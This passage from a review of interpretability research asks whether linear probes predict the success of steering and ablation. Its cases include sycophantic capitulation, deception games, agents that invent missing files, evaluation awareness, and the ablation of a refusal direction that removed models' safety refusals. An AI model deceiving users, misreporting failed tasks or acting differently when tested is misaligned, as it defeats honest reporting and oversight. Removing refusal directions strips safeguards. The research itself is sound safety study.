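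Researchers can run a similar check on text by changing how the model has to express its answer. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. Steering had a standardized effect of 4.94 relative to random directions with the original answer letters, but the average effect was zero when the researchers reversed the letters. A direction that represented only the concept would have had the same effect after the reversal, while one that represented only a letter would have had the opposite effect. The average of zero suggests that the direction represented a mixture of the two, or that results differed across models and concepts. The effect was large again in two other answer formats, so the direction did not represent only a preference for a letter.

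*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a similar failure with function vectors. When the researchers kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, which suggests that the vectors favored particular outputs instead of making the model compute the answer.

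## What happened when weakly decodable directions were tested

### Giving in when a user objects

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, investigated whether this behavior, which they call capitulation, depends on a single direction in the residual stream. They studied eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and set their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting any data. They proceeded as follows:

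1. Ask the model a trivia question from a pool of 568.
2. Object to its answer by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or appealing to what other people think. Each type of objection has five wordings.
3. Have another language model judge the second answer. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a hold is a correct answer that stays correct.
4. For each question that produced both flips and holds, subtract the average hold activation from the average flip activation at the last token before the reply. Average these differences over questions to get the direction.
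5. Measure the direction's AUROC, leaving out each question in turn when fitting it.

A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly above the scores from shuffled labels. Directions from the three models with 7 billion or more parameters passed, while those from the five smaller models failed, with AUROCs between 0.569 and 0.678.

Aamir and Bin Adil then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and counted flips on questions they had not used for fitting:

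| Model | AUROC | Flips before ablation (percent) | Change (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 24.0 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passed) | 21.2 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 17.8 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

They conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance and that statistical significance does not, since the direction in Qwen-1.5B had also beaten shuffled labels.

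Three models can't establish this. If probe quality had nothing to do with the effect, the strongest direction would still produce the largest drop one time in three. The estimates are not even in the predicted order, because ablating the weakest direction lowered flips by 2.1 points while ablating the middle one raised them by 1.4. The interval for the weakest direction also includes −4.8, so it may have worked as well as the strongest. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the 2.7-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 2.7. (The comparison is a little less even in relative terms. A drop as large as Qwen-7B's, about 27 percent of all flips, would be 6.5 points in Qwen-1.5B, which is just outside the interval.)

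The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a drop of 4.8 points, so a direction can pass the test and still have little or no effect when ablated. But Llama's AUROC is not clearly lower than Qwen-7B's. If each question used for fitting had supplied one flip and one hold, both AUROCs would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the gap of 0.068 could easily be due to chance. The software required for the ablation also caused Llama to produce repetitive text in 13 percent of the episodes in this experiment, with or without the ablation itself.

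An ablation on a fourth model, Qwen-14B, could have tested the pattern. The model passed with an AUROC of 0.720, so the original plan required the ablation, but the researchers postponed it because of a spending limit. They predict it would have no effect.

Aamir and Bin Adil don't report refitting a probe after the ablation. They fitted the direction at one layer and removed it from every layer, but the difference between flips and holds may lie along a different direction at other layers. Llama may therefore have kept the information that the ablation was supposed to remove. They also don't report ablating a random direction in Qwen-7B. Their negative control was the failed direction in Qwen-1.5B, which can't show how a different model responds to losing an arbitrary direction. The share of replies in which Qwen-7B withdrew its answer without giving another fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 percent,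 which is some evidence against general damage.

Even the AUROC of 0.778 may partly reflect the type of objection. The model received each type once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different types. Qwen-7B flipped only after simple doubt on 49 questions and only after distress on 15, so a direction that merely recognized simple doubt would score above chance. Shuffling the labels within each question would not reveal this problem.

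Attention heads in the first layer have access to little more than the words, yet 57 percent of them in Qwen-7B separated flips from holds better than their shuffled-label thresholds, compared with only 25 percent in the middle layers. To check whether the original direction only detected the type of objection, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type. In Qwen-7B, the cosines between these directions were all positive, at 0.10 to 0.50, so the original direction probably reflects more than objection type. The study is reasonable evidence that Qwen-7B's capitulation depends partly on one direction, but not that an AUROC of 0.70 is a useful threshold for intervening.

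### Medical errors that steering did not correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct a model's wrong answers to medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each training question ten times, with written reasoning. When at least six answers were right, Liu labeled the wrong ones "overthinking", since the model could usually answer the question. Liu then used a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the response to distinguish overthinking from other errors.

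The probe was weak by every measure given here. It was right 71.6 percent of the time, a figure Liu calls balanced accuracy in the abstract but plain accuracy in the detailed results. Always choosing the larger class would be right 66.7 percent of the time. The probe's balanced accuracy was 62.3 percent, its AUROC was 0.672, and it recognized only 34 percent of the overthinking errors.

Liu tried 29 combinations of direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. In the main variant, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.8 to +2.4. The code worked, since it successfully steered the model toward refusal. The steering was also strong enough to change 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the three settings Liu examined closely, but it generally spoiled at least as many answers as it corrected. The probe's confidence on a question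 had no relation to whether steering helped (r = −0.002).

The experiment could still have missed a gain of about 2 points. Liu argues that 29 results near zero make this extremely unlikely, but those results are far from independent because all 29 used related directions, mostly on the same questions.

Removing the overthinking direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction therefore seems to matter for the model's accuracy, though ten is a small comparison group. In the abstract, Liu attributes the loss to LEACE, but the experiment used ordinary ablation of the difference of means. A variant that accounted for variation within classes lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance.

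A more accurate probe did not lead to better steering. It distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5 percent accuracy, but steering along the corresponding direction raised the model's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which could again be due to chance. Liu did find a use for a correctness probe that required no intervention. When the model withheld the 40 percent of answers that the probe scored as least reliable, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points.

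### Paper losses and realized losses

People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a loss they have realized, for instance by selling the shares. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied this realization effect in Gemma 3 4B. They computed a direction at layer 18 as the difference of means between realized and paper outcomes, using 756 pairs of prompts. The direction ranked 91.1 percent of new pairs correctly, and 80.6 percent of pairs that asked the model for a bet or an investment decision. Because the direction distinguished the outcomes fairly well, the study tests decodability in general more than weak probes.

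Steering hardly affected the model's bets, which could range from 1 to 1,000 francs. At a dose of 50, steering toward "realized" raised the average bet by 7 francs, and steering toward "paper" raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every dose.

Walsh and Barkett argue that the pushes were not simply too weak, since even a weak push should have opposite effects in opposite directions. But if the effect is small enough, noise will hide the reversal. In the prompts that asked for decisions, realized and paper outcomes differed by 137 on average along the direction. If that figure uses the same unit-length direction as the steering, a push of 50 was only about a third of the natural difference. The largest push, 150, slightly exceeded that difference and raised the average bet by 13 francs, so it is better evidence of a null result than the push of 50. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals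 for any of these changes.

Steering may also have had little to control. Pairs that differed more along the direction did not differ more in their bets (r = 0.07). When Walsh and Barkett gave similar prompts to 25 models, the models' bets did not follow the human pattern either.

In another test, the model classified each scenario as realized or paper. It chose "realized" 14 percent of the time without steering, 12 percent when steered toward "paper" and 20 percent when steered toward "realized". Some of these prompts repeated the instructions by mistake, so the result is only suggestive. The direction may carry the intended meaning without affecting how the model bets.

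### Refusals and wrong answers

In the study by Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one direction steered the model and another did not. Qwen3-1.7B answered 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. It was right on 30 percent and refused to answer 19 percent. On the rest it confabulated, confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question:

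| Distinction | Probe accuracy (percent) | Best classifier without activations (percent) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or confabulation | 89.4 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| Correct or not | 82.4 | 80.0 | 2.4 |

Both probes look accurate, but the correctness probe is weak because it beats its controls by only 2.4 points. That is less than the 3.1-point standard deviation of its accuracy across parts of the data.

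Kazei then steered the model on 30 questions where it had confabulated, pushing the activation once, just before the reply began. With a push toward refusal about as large as the activation itself, 97 percent of the replies began with typical refusal wording, usually "As of", compared with 10 percent without the push. But only 30 percent of the replies were refusals, and in the rest the model went on to give an answer. Random directions and a direction from shuffled labels produced refusals in at most 13 percent of cases.

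When Kazei instead forced the replies to begin with "As", without changing any activations, 37 percent became refusals. The direction's effect on the first word can therefore explain its effect on refusal.

Steering along the correctness direction showed no sign of controlling whether the model answered correctly. At the largest dose, 17 percent of the wrong answers became right whether Kazei steered toward correctness or away from it. Across all six doses, the corrections came from only 10 of the 30 questions, and the model seems to have already been close to the right answer on these.

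Kazei's explanation is that a model can refuse any question with the same opening, while a correct answer requires a specific fact. This would also explain why steering failed on the medical questions. The right option might be A for one patient and D for another, so a fixed push toward "correct" doesn't determine which option to choose.

The study also shows that probe quality does not always predict the effect of an intervention. Kazei trained a second refusal probe on the same activations, taken before the model's final normalization step. The two probes had similar accuracy, 88.9 and 89.4 percent, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.49. At the same dose, steering along the first probe's direction made 92 percent of replies begin with refusal wording, compared with 41 percent for the second.

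A direction that Kazei optimized to produce refusal openings worked better than either. At a third of the dose, it reached 100 percent, compared with 35 percent for the first probe's direction.

### Function vectors and the logit lens

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports cases where steering worked even though the answer seemed unreadable inside the model. Nadaf made a function vector for each task by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. The study used 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving the past tense of a verb, and six models, for a total of 72 combinations.

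Steering counted as successful if the model then solved more than 10 percent of the problems. To test decodability, Nadaf used the logit lens, and counted an answer as readable if it was among the lens's ten most likely tokens in more than 10 percent of cases at some layer:

| | Steering succeeded | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens could read the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens could not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

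The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Because it uses no training or labels, it can only read information that is already in the form the model uses for its output, which often appears only in late layers. A trained probe can learn to read other forms. The lens also tests for the answer, such as "Paris", while the function vector is supposed to convey the task, such as naming the capital. The 10 combinations are therefore not examples of weak probes.

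Nadaf also trained nonlinear probes, with a control task, on these 10 combinations. The probes could read the answer in five. In three of the other five, the task was to name an object's color. There are so few common colors that control probes with shuffled labels included the right color in their ten guesses at least 88 percent of the time. A real probe could hardly do better, so these three cases are weak evidence of whether the model encodes the color. The failures in the remaining two are more convincing, but each of those tasks had fewer than 90 words for training and testing combined.

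The scoring may have caused part of the mismatch. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced the right capital in up to 88 percent of cases, but the right token was in the lens's top ten in at most 7.8 percent, even after steering. If that figure includes the last layer, either the capital usually came after the first generated token, or the scoring checked for a different form of it, such as one without a leading space.

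Function vectors still show that steering with a single fixed direction can lead to "Paris" on one prompt and "Rome" on another if it makes the model perform a computation it can already do. Steering tended to work best on tasks that the model could partly solve without it, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Steering toward correct answers on medical questions may fail because no single missing computation would fix all the errors.

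### Trained probes with low accuracy

Few controlled experiments have steered a model successfully using the direction from a weak trained probe. The difference of means in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments comes close, because it steered truthfulness well despite being a mediocre probe. But other directions at the same layer decoded truthfulness easily. Mehrafarin and Konstas also steered successfully on a task where their probe performed close to chance, but they used a separate direction for each question.

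Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, report a related result for a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and processes them like tokens. They trained it to count 1 to 10 objects. Then they took the activation at one object's patch in an image of two objects and inserted it into an image of that object alone. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the patch looked the same in both images. Linear probes decoded the count poorly from such patches at those layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90 percent accurate, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

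They swapped whole activations, however, so the result is no evidence that steering along a weak probe's direction will succeed. The probes also had a harder task than the swaps in this example, because they had to distinguish ten counts, with about 75 training images for each. The activations might have separated one object from two quite well. The result is still a good reason not to rule out a location just because a probe scores poorly there.

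Successes may also be rare because researchers seldom test weak directions. In an earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil did not ablate the directions they found because the AUROCs were too low. Skipping such tests saves effort, but then nobody finds out whether the weak directions would have worked.

### Explanations for the mismatch

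Several explanations could account for a weak probe, and they predict different results from an intervention:

| Explanation | Likely effect of intervening | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors in the labels | Possibly strong, given enough examples | Relabel a sample by hand and score the probe on it |
| Too little data | Weak or absent | Compare directions from two halves of the data |
| Wrong layer or position | Absent there, possibly strong elsewhere | Swap whole activations at several locations |
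| Nonlinear coding | Weak along any single direction | Compare linear and nonlinear probes, with a control task for each |
| A by-product that the model doesn't use | Absent | Swap the whole activation where the probe reads the concept |
| A direction that acts on output style | Strong, but mainly on wording | Force the wording without changing activations |

**Random label errors** lower a probe's score without necessarily spoiling its direction. If a fraction $e$ of the labels in each of two equal classes is wrong at random, a direction with a true AUROC of $A$ will appear to score

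$$A_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1-2e)(A - 0.5)$$

With 10 percent of labels wrong ($e = 0.1$), a true AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.70, the capitulation study's threshold. The difference of means shrinks by the same factor as the AUROC's distance from 0.5, $1-2e$, but on average still points the same way. With enough examples, steering along it should therefore work as well as it would with perfect labels.

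The capitulation labels were noisy. The judging model disagreed with one of the researchers on 19 percent of 200 replies, and running the models at lower numerical precision changed about 10 percent of the labels. But random errors can't explain why ablating a well-estimated direction has no effect, whereas systematic errors can because they change the direction itself.

**Too little data** makes both the score and the direction unreliable. In a pilot for *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, a direction fitted to 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions had an AUROC of 0.814 on those same examples. With more data and held-out questions, the AUROC was at most 0.58. Ablating an imprecise direction also removes very little. If its cosine with the true direction is 0.5, 87 percent of the distance between the class averages remains. But a shortage of data doesn't easily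 explain why ablation worked in Qwen-7B and failed in Llama-8B, since Llama's direction came from 84 questions and Qwen's from 75.

Using the wrong layer or position could plausibly explain several of the failures. Liu's probe read the activation at the end of the response, after the model had already made its mistake. A similar probe at the end of the prompt was only 54.4 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Directions from that earlier position were almost at right angles to the later ones, and steering along them didn't help either. Walsh and Barkett tried only one layer and one position.

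Even an accurate probe may give little help in choosing which layer to intervene on. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

If an intervention can't work anywhere, a null result at one location is not evidence about that location. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tested whether its intervention could work by pushing the activation where the model was about to state its answer. A push 40 percent as long as the activation changed none of 400 answers.

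The evidence for **nonlinear coding** is weaker than it first appears. Liu trained a small network to adjust the activations on medical questions, and it corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. But nonlinear probes detected the errors hardly any better than linear ones did. The network may have helped because it could push each activation in a different direction, and the gain (p = 0.025) may also be due to chance, given how many attempts had failed before it. Nadaf's nonlinear probes decoded answers that the logit lens missed, but Nadaf did not train ordinary linear probes for comparison, and those might have decoded the answers too.

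The count in the final layers of Huang and Chang's model is best explained as **an unused by-product**. Probes could read it there, but swapping the entire activation at an object's patch had no effect, so a poorly chosen direction can't explain the result. The by-product explanation fits the medical study less well, because removing the overthinking direction did harm. Liu suggests that the direction either overlaps with computations the model needs or is itself necessary for correct reasoning, but the data can't distinguish between the two.

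A direction can also seem unused because its parts have opposite effects. Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of features to which both their truth probe and the model's answer were sensitive. The number of changed answers rose at first and then fell. The last features they removed pushed the answers the other way.

**An effect on output style** can make steering look more successful than it is. Kazei's refusal direction passed comparisons with random directions and shuffled labels, and only forcing the opening word revealed that it did little beyond changing that word. Weak probes are especially prone to this problem because their few points above chance may come entirely from wording that tends to accompany the concept. Steering could then reliably change that wording, and a judge that relies on the same cues would score this as a change in the concept.

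## Truth, deception and evaluation awareness as test cases

### Refusal as the standard for comparison

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that they stopped 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, from refusing most harmful requests by ablating a single direction in each. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions. They chose the direction that worked best in trial interventions and ablated it at every layer and position. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests too.

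For these models, the evidence supports all three claims: the direction is decodable, the models use it when they refuse, and intervening on it can increase or decrease refusal. The labels recorded only whether a request was harmful, but the intervention experiments measured refusals directly. By comparison, ablating the capitulation direction in Qwen2.5-7B prevented only about a quarter of the flips.

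Refusal is also an unusually easy target. As Kazei noted, a refusal can open with the same words whatever the request. People mostly agree on which requests are harmful, and a reader can usually tell whether the model refused. But to judge whether a reply is a lie, the reader has to know what the model took to be true.

### Truth and the expected answer

Truth probes are hard to interpret because a model's answers usually match the truth in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the consequences with a simple game. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

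| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and each prompt redefines which letter means 0 and which means 1.

For allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. The paper calls this perfect aliasing. For rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. Someone who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

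Training on allies and rivals together makes the two labels differ. These are the AUROCs for the secret bit on held-out rival trials, at the last layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals (percent) | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
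| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Mistral gave every rival the same value, so about half its answers were correct by chance. Its ally-trained probe still ranked the trials by truth. Under perfect aliasing, then, the training data can't rule out that a probe will follow the prescribed answer, but the probe won't necessarily do so.

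The probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, and the study did not compare training sets of equal size, but more examples from allies alone could not have separated the labels. More seriously, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes on Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 deeper in the network, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably in the harder version.

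High validation accuracy doesn't rule out aliasing. The study gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. For one wording, the new probe and an older one trained under another wording both scored perfectly on allies, but on rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986. Researchers choosing a direction for an intervention by its accuracy on the honest answers given to allies could have picked either.

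### Why the truth interventions settled nothing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* also reports ablation and steering, but draws no conclusion about whether the models use the bit. The experiments were meant partly to compare models trained to deceive with models instructed to deceive. Ablation revealed no difference between them, but the bit could still be decoded afterward. As in Jiang's experiments, an ablation that leaves the concept in place can't show whether the model needs it.

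Steering was ambiguous for another reason. In the reward-trained Gemma, pushes of up to 1.35 times the length of a typical activation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, a push of 2.18 times the typical length made 56.9 percent of answers to rivals truthful when the secret bit was 1.

The push was the same on every trial, so it may only have made the model favor the answer 1 rather than restoring its honesty. That answer is truthful only when the bit is 1. If the push had instead strengthened the model's representation of the bit as 1, a model that lies by reversing the bit should have kept answering 0. The result therefore fits a preference for one answer better than a change in what the model took to be true. The ablation by Tiwari and colleagues has a similar problem, since it mainly made Gemma say "False" more often.

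Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by taking a trial where the bit is 0 and replacing the component along the probe's direction with the one from an ally trial where the bit is 1. If the component carries the bit, the model should output 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. If it carries the answer, the model should output 1 to both.

In this game, a probe can decode the secret bit in all four model families, but there is no good evidence that the models use the probe's direction or that it controls honesty. The evidence for control is better on ordinary questions, where steering along difference-of-means directions, the kind *The Geometry of Truth* favors, has moved several models toward true answers. The labels in those experiments recorded whether an answer was true, not whether the model believed it.

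### Deception probes and the prompts that define them

Many deception probes are trained on examples that contain no lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), the model received an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by a factual statement without its last five tokens, such as "The blue whale is the". The statement was the same under both instructions, and the researchers cut it short so that the probe could not detect whether it was true. They labeled each example only by its instruction.

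The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B and tested them on separate examples of honest and deceptive replies. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of statements and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent. These shares depend on what the researchers varied. They tried only three layers in Gemma, and a wider range would probably have increased the layer's share. Even so, two teams' "deception probes" may use quite different directions.

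Performance also depended on the kind of deception. Across ten test sets, a probe trained with standard instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. On one set, in which prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, its AUROC was 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe trained with instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same set. Choosing the best instructions for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues made that choice after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit.

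Probes trained on each test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. As with Yoo and Skapars' sandbagging probes, the activations contained much more information for separating honest replies from deceptive ones than the transferred probes used, although some of it may be cues specific to each dataset.

### An apparent steering success in Rift

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) collected honest answers and lies from three small models of different families. Nyoma obtained the lies by asking the models to stay in character in a story where a certain fact is wrong. Because the models' activations have different sizes, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 fixed prompts. A probe trained on one family could usually recognize the lies of another, with an average AUROC of 0.93.

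The study then took the difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's mean activations for lies and for honest answers, and added it while the model answered questions it normally got right. The steered answers were incoherent, such as "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest, but they initially counted as 8 successes out of 8 because none contained the correct word. When success required a specific, plausible false answer, the count fell to 0 of 8 at every layer and strength. In the reverse test, subtracting the direction while the model was lying restored the truth in 0 of 8 cases.

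Nyoma's conclusion that deception in these models is readable but not writable goes beyond the evidence. Zero steering successes in eight independent cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31 percent. The probe with an AUROC of 0.93 used similarity scores across model families, while the steering used ordinary activations in one model. The experiments therefore did not show that the same direction was good for detecting deception but useless for controlling it.

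The steering direction may mostly have represented fiction, since the lies came from a storytelling prompt and the honest answers from short, direct questions. This would fit the strange outputs. However, a direction derived from a bluffing game, with no story, didn't work either. Prompt length is another possible confound. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones, transfer between the Qwen and SmolLM2 families still worked, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding itself disturbed Phi-3 unusually strongly, so it is unclear how much of the original result came from length.

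Steering also had a small effect in another experiment in the same paper, in which Nyoma fine-tuned GPT-2 small to answer falsely after a trigger word. Pushing the model's activations toward honesty raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20. *Rift* is therefore good evidence that these small models' activations differ when a prompt asks them to lie, but it leaves open whether the models use that difference. Its best-known steering result is a failure to control one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

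### Steering that changed deceptive behavior

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, obtained much larger effects in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For instructed deception, the system prompt contained an instruction to be honest, to fabricate or to omit something. For spontaneous deception, it contained only a motive to deceive. In one scenario, the model compiles a factory's safety logs, reporting an injury would lead to heavy fines, and a user asks whether the injury happened. Another language model compared each reply with the facts in the prompt and labeled it honest, a fabrication or an omission.

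A probe on the response tokens recognized spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.981. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe scored only 0.604, and its balanced accuracy was 53 percent. Yet the difference of means from that weak position generally steered better than the one from the response. These are the average deception scores, from 0 to 100, when Luikham applied directions from the last prompt token to the scenarios that supplied only a motive:

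| Behavior and source of the direction | Unsteered | Toward deception | Away from deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, spontaneous | 6.2 | 45.9 | 3.6 |
| Fabrication, instructed | 6.2 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| Fabrication, six random directions | 6.2 | 3.9 to 7.3 | 4.1 to 10.5 |
| Omission, spontaneous | 49.7 | 87.8 | 14.0 |
| Omission, instructed | 49.7 | 75.5 | 17.4 |
| Omission, six random directions | 49.7 | 37.1 to 51.7 | 44.7 to 59.9 |

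The replies remained mostly coherent at this strength. A push 1.5 times as strong along the spontaneous fabrication direction was less effective. It produced a deception score of 29.0, and coherence fell to 68 out of 100.

This is one of the clearest cases of strong steering from a position where a probe was weak. The probe may have scored badly because the model's answer was not yet determined. If the same prompt can lead to a lie in one run and an honest answer in another, no probe at that position can predict every outcome. Like random label errors, this would lower the probe's score but leave the difference of means usable. Response tokens are easier to classify because they already contain the lie, but by then it may be too late to prevent it.

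However, the experiment didn't test the weak probe's own weights. The probe distinguished deceptive from honest replies in general, while the steering used a separate difference of means for each kind of deception and added it at 14 layers. Testing six random directions is enough to rule out the possibility that any large push would work, but not to show that the steering directions are specific to deception. A direction for defending the company's interests, for example, might have had the same effect.

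The two sources of directions also don't point to a single representation of deception. At layer 35, the directions from the last prompt token had cosines with those from the other source of only 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission, where chance is about 0.011. Two directions almost at right angles can therefore both make the model deceive. The evidence supports the claim that deception can be decoded from the response and controlled in both directions. Without an ablation or a swap, it doesn't establish that the model uses either direction when it deceives.

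In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) steered agents based on Qwen3-14B. Each agent had a task it could not properly complete, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. An honest agent reported the problem, while a deceptive one might invent the file. Before any such behavior appeared, a detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of about 0.9. But predictions from the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.512, close to chance, which rose to 0.80 after ten steps.

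When the detector flagged a run as likely to become deceptive, the researchers pushed the activations toward honesty at every layer. Of 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest and 7 became invalid. Of 48 flagged runs that would have been honest, 13 became deceptive.

Li and colleagues report no control with random directions. The 13 runs that went the wrong way give a rough estimate of how often a push might change the outcome through disruption alone. If disruption had reversed the deceptive runs at the same rate, 27 percent, about 58 would have become honest, far fewer than the 121 that did. So the direction probably did promote honest reports, though a proper control is still needed. The push may also have made the agent quicker to give up. Every task contained an obstacle, so an agent that always reported failure would have scored as perfectly honest. Testing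 the same push on tasks the agent can complete would show whether it gives up more readily.

These labels describe behavior. A fabricated file misleads the user whether or not the model meant to deceive, so Li and colleagues don't treat their signal as evidence of intent. Such a signal may be enough to prevent false reports, but to learn whether a model is scheming, researchers would also need evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

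### What evaluation-awareness probes read

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it expects a test would make safety evaluations misleading, so researchers have tried to detect this awareness and to suppress it. They have no direct record of when a model notices a test, and the available substitutes measure different things:

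| Label | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt, such as a benchmark or a real chat | Where the prompt came from | Whether the model noticed |
| A statement in the prompt that this is a test | What the prompt claims | Awareness the model infers from other cues |
| The model's answer to "Is this a test?" | Its judgment when asked | Whether it had considered this before the question |
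| A remark in the model's written reasoning | Awareness it puts into words | Awareness it keeps to itself |

Labels based on a prompt's source are particularly easy to confuse with its format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, then rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the originals. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

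When the training data included both formats in each class, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2 percent. Devbunova takes this as evidence that the new probe learned the context. But all the ordinary requests came from one collection of chats and all the evaluation prompts from four other datasets, so the probe may have separated them by source or topic instead. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as an evaluation, although both are collections of harmful requests for testing models.

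A different probe gave nearly the opposite result. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the best general-purpose probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on the number of special characters. The probe classified 37 to 100 percent of the prompts in each of four deception tests as evaluations. The models and test sets differ, but the probes' results on safety tests are so far apart that they probably don't measure the same concept.

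Models also rely on format when asked directly whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models on this question. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, where format no longer indicated the answer, Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Larger models may depend on format less. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited format or artificial-looking details in over 90 percent of their explanations, and models near 12 billion in about 60 percent. These explanations may not reflect the models' actual reasons.

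Probes can transfer from explicit statements to real prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a test or ordinary use. This direction separated real chats from honesty-benchmark prompts in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Matching the training pairs makes format a less likely explanation for the separation, although the chats and the benchmark still differ in topic and style.

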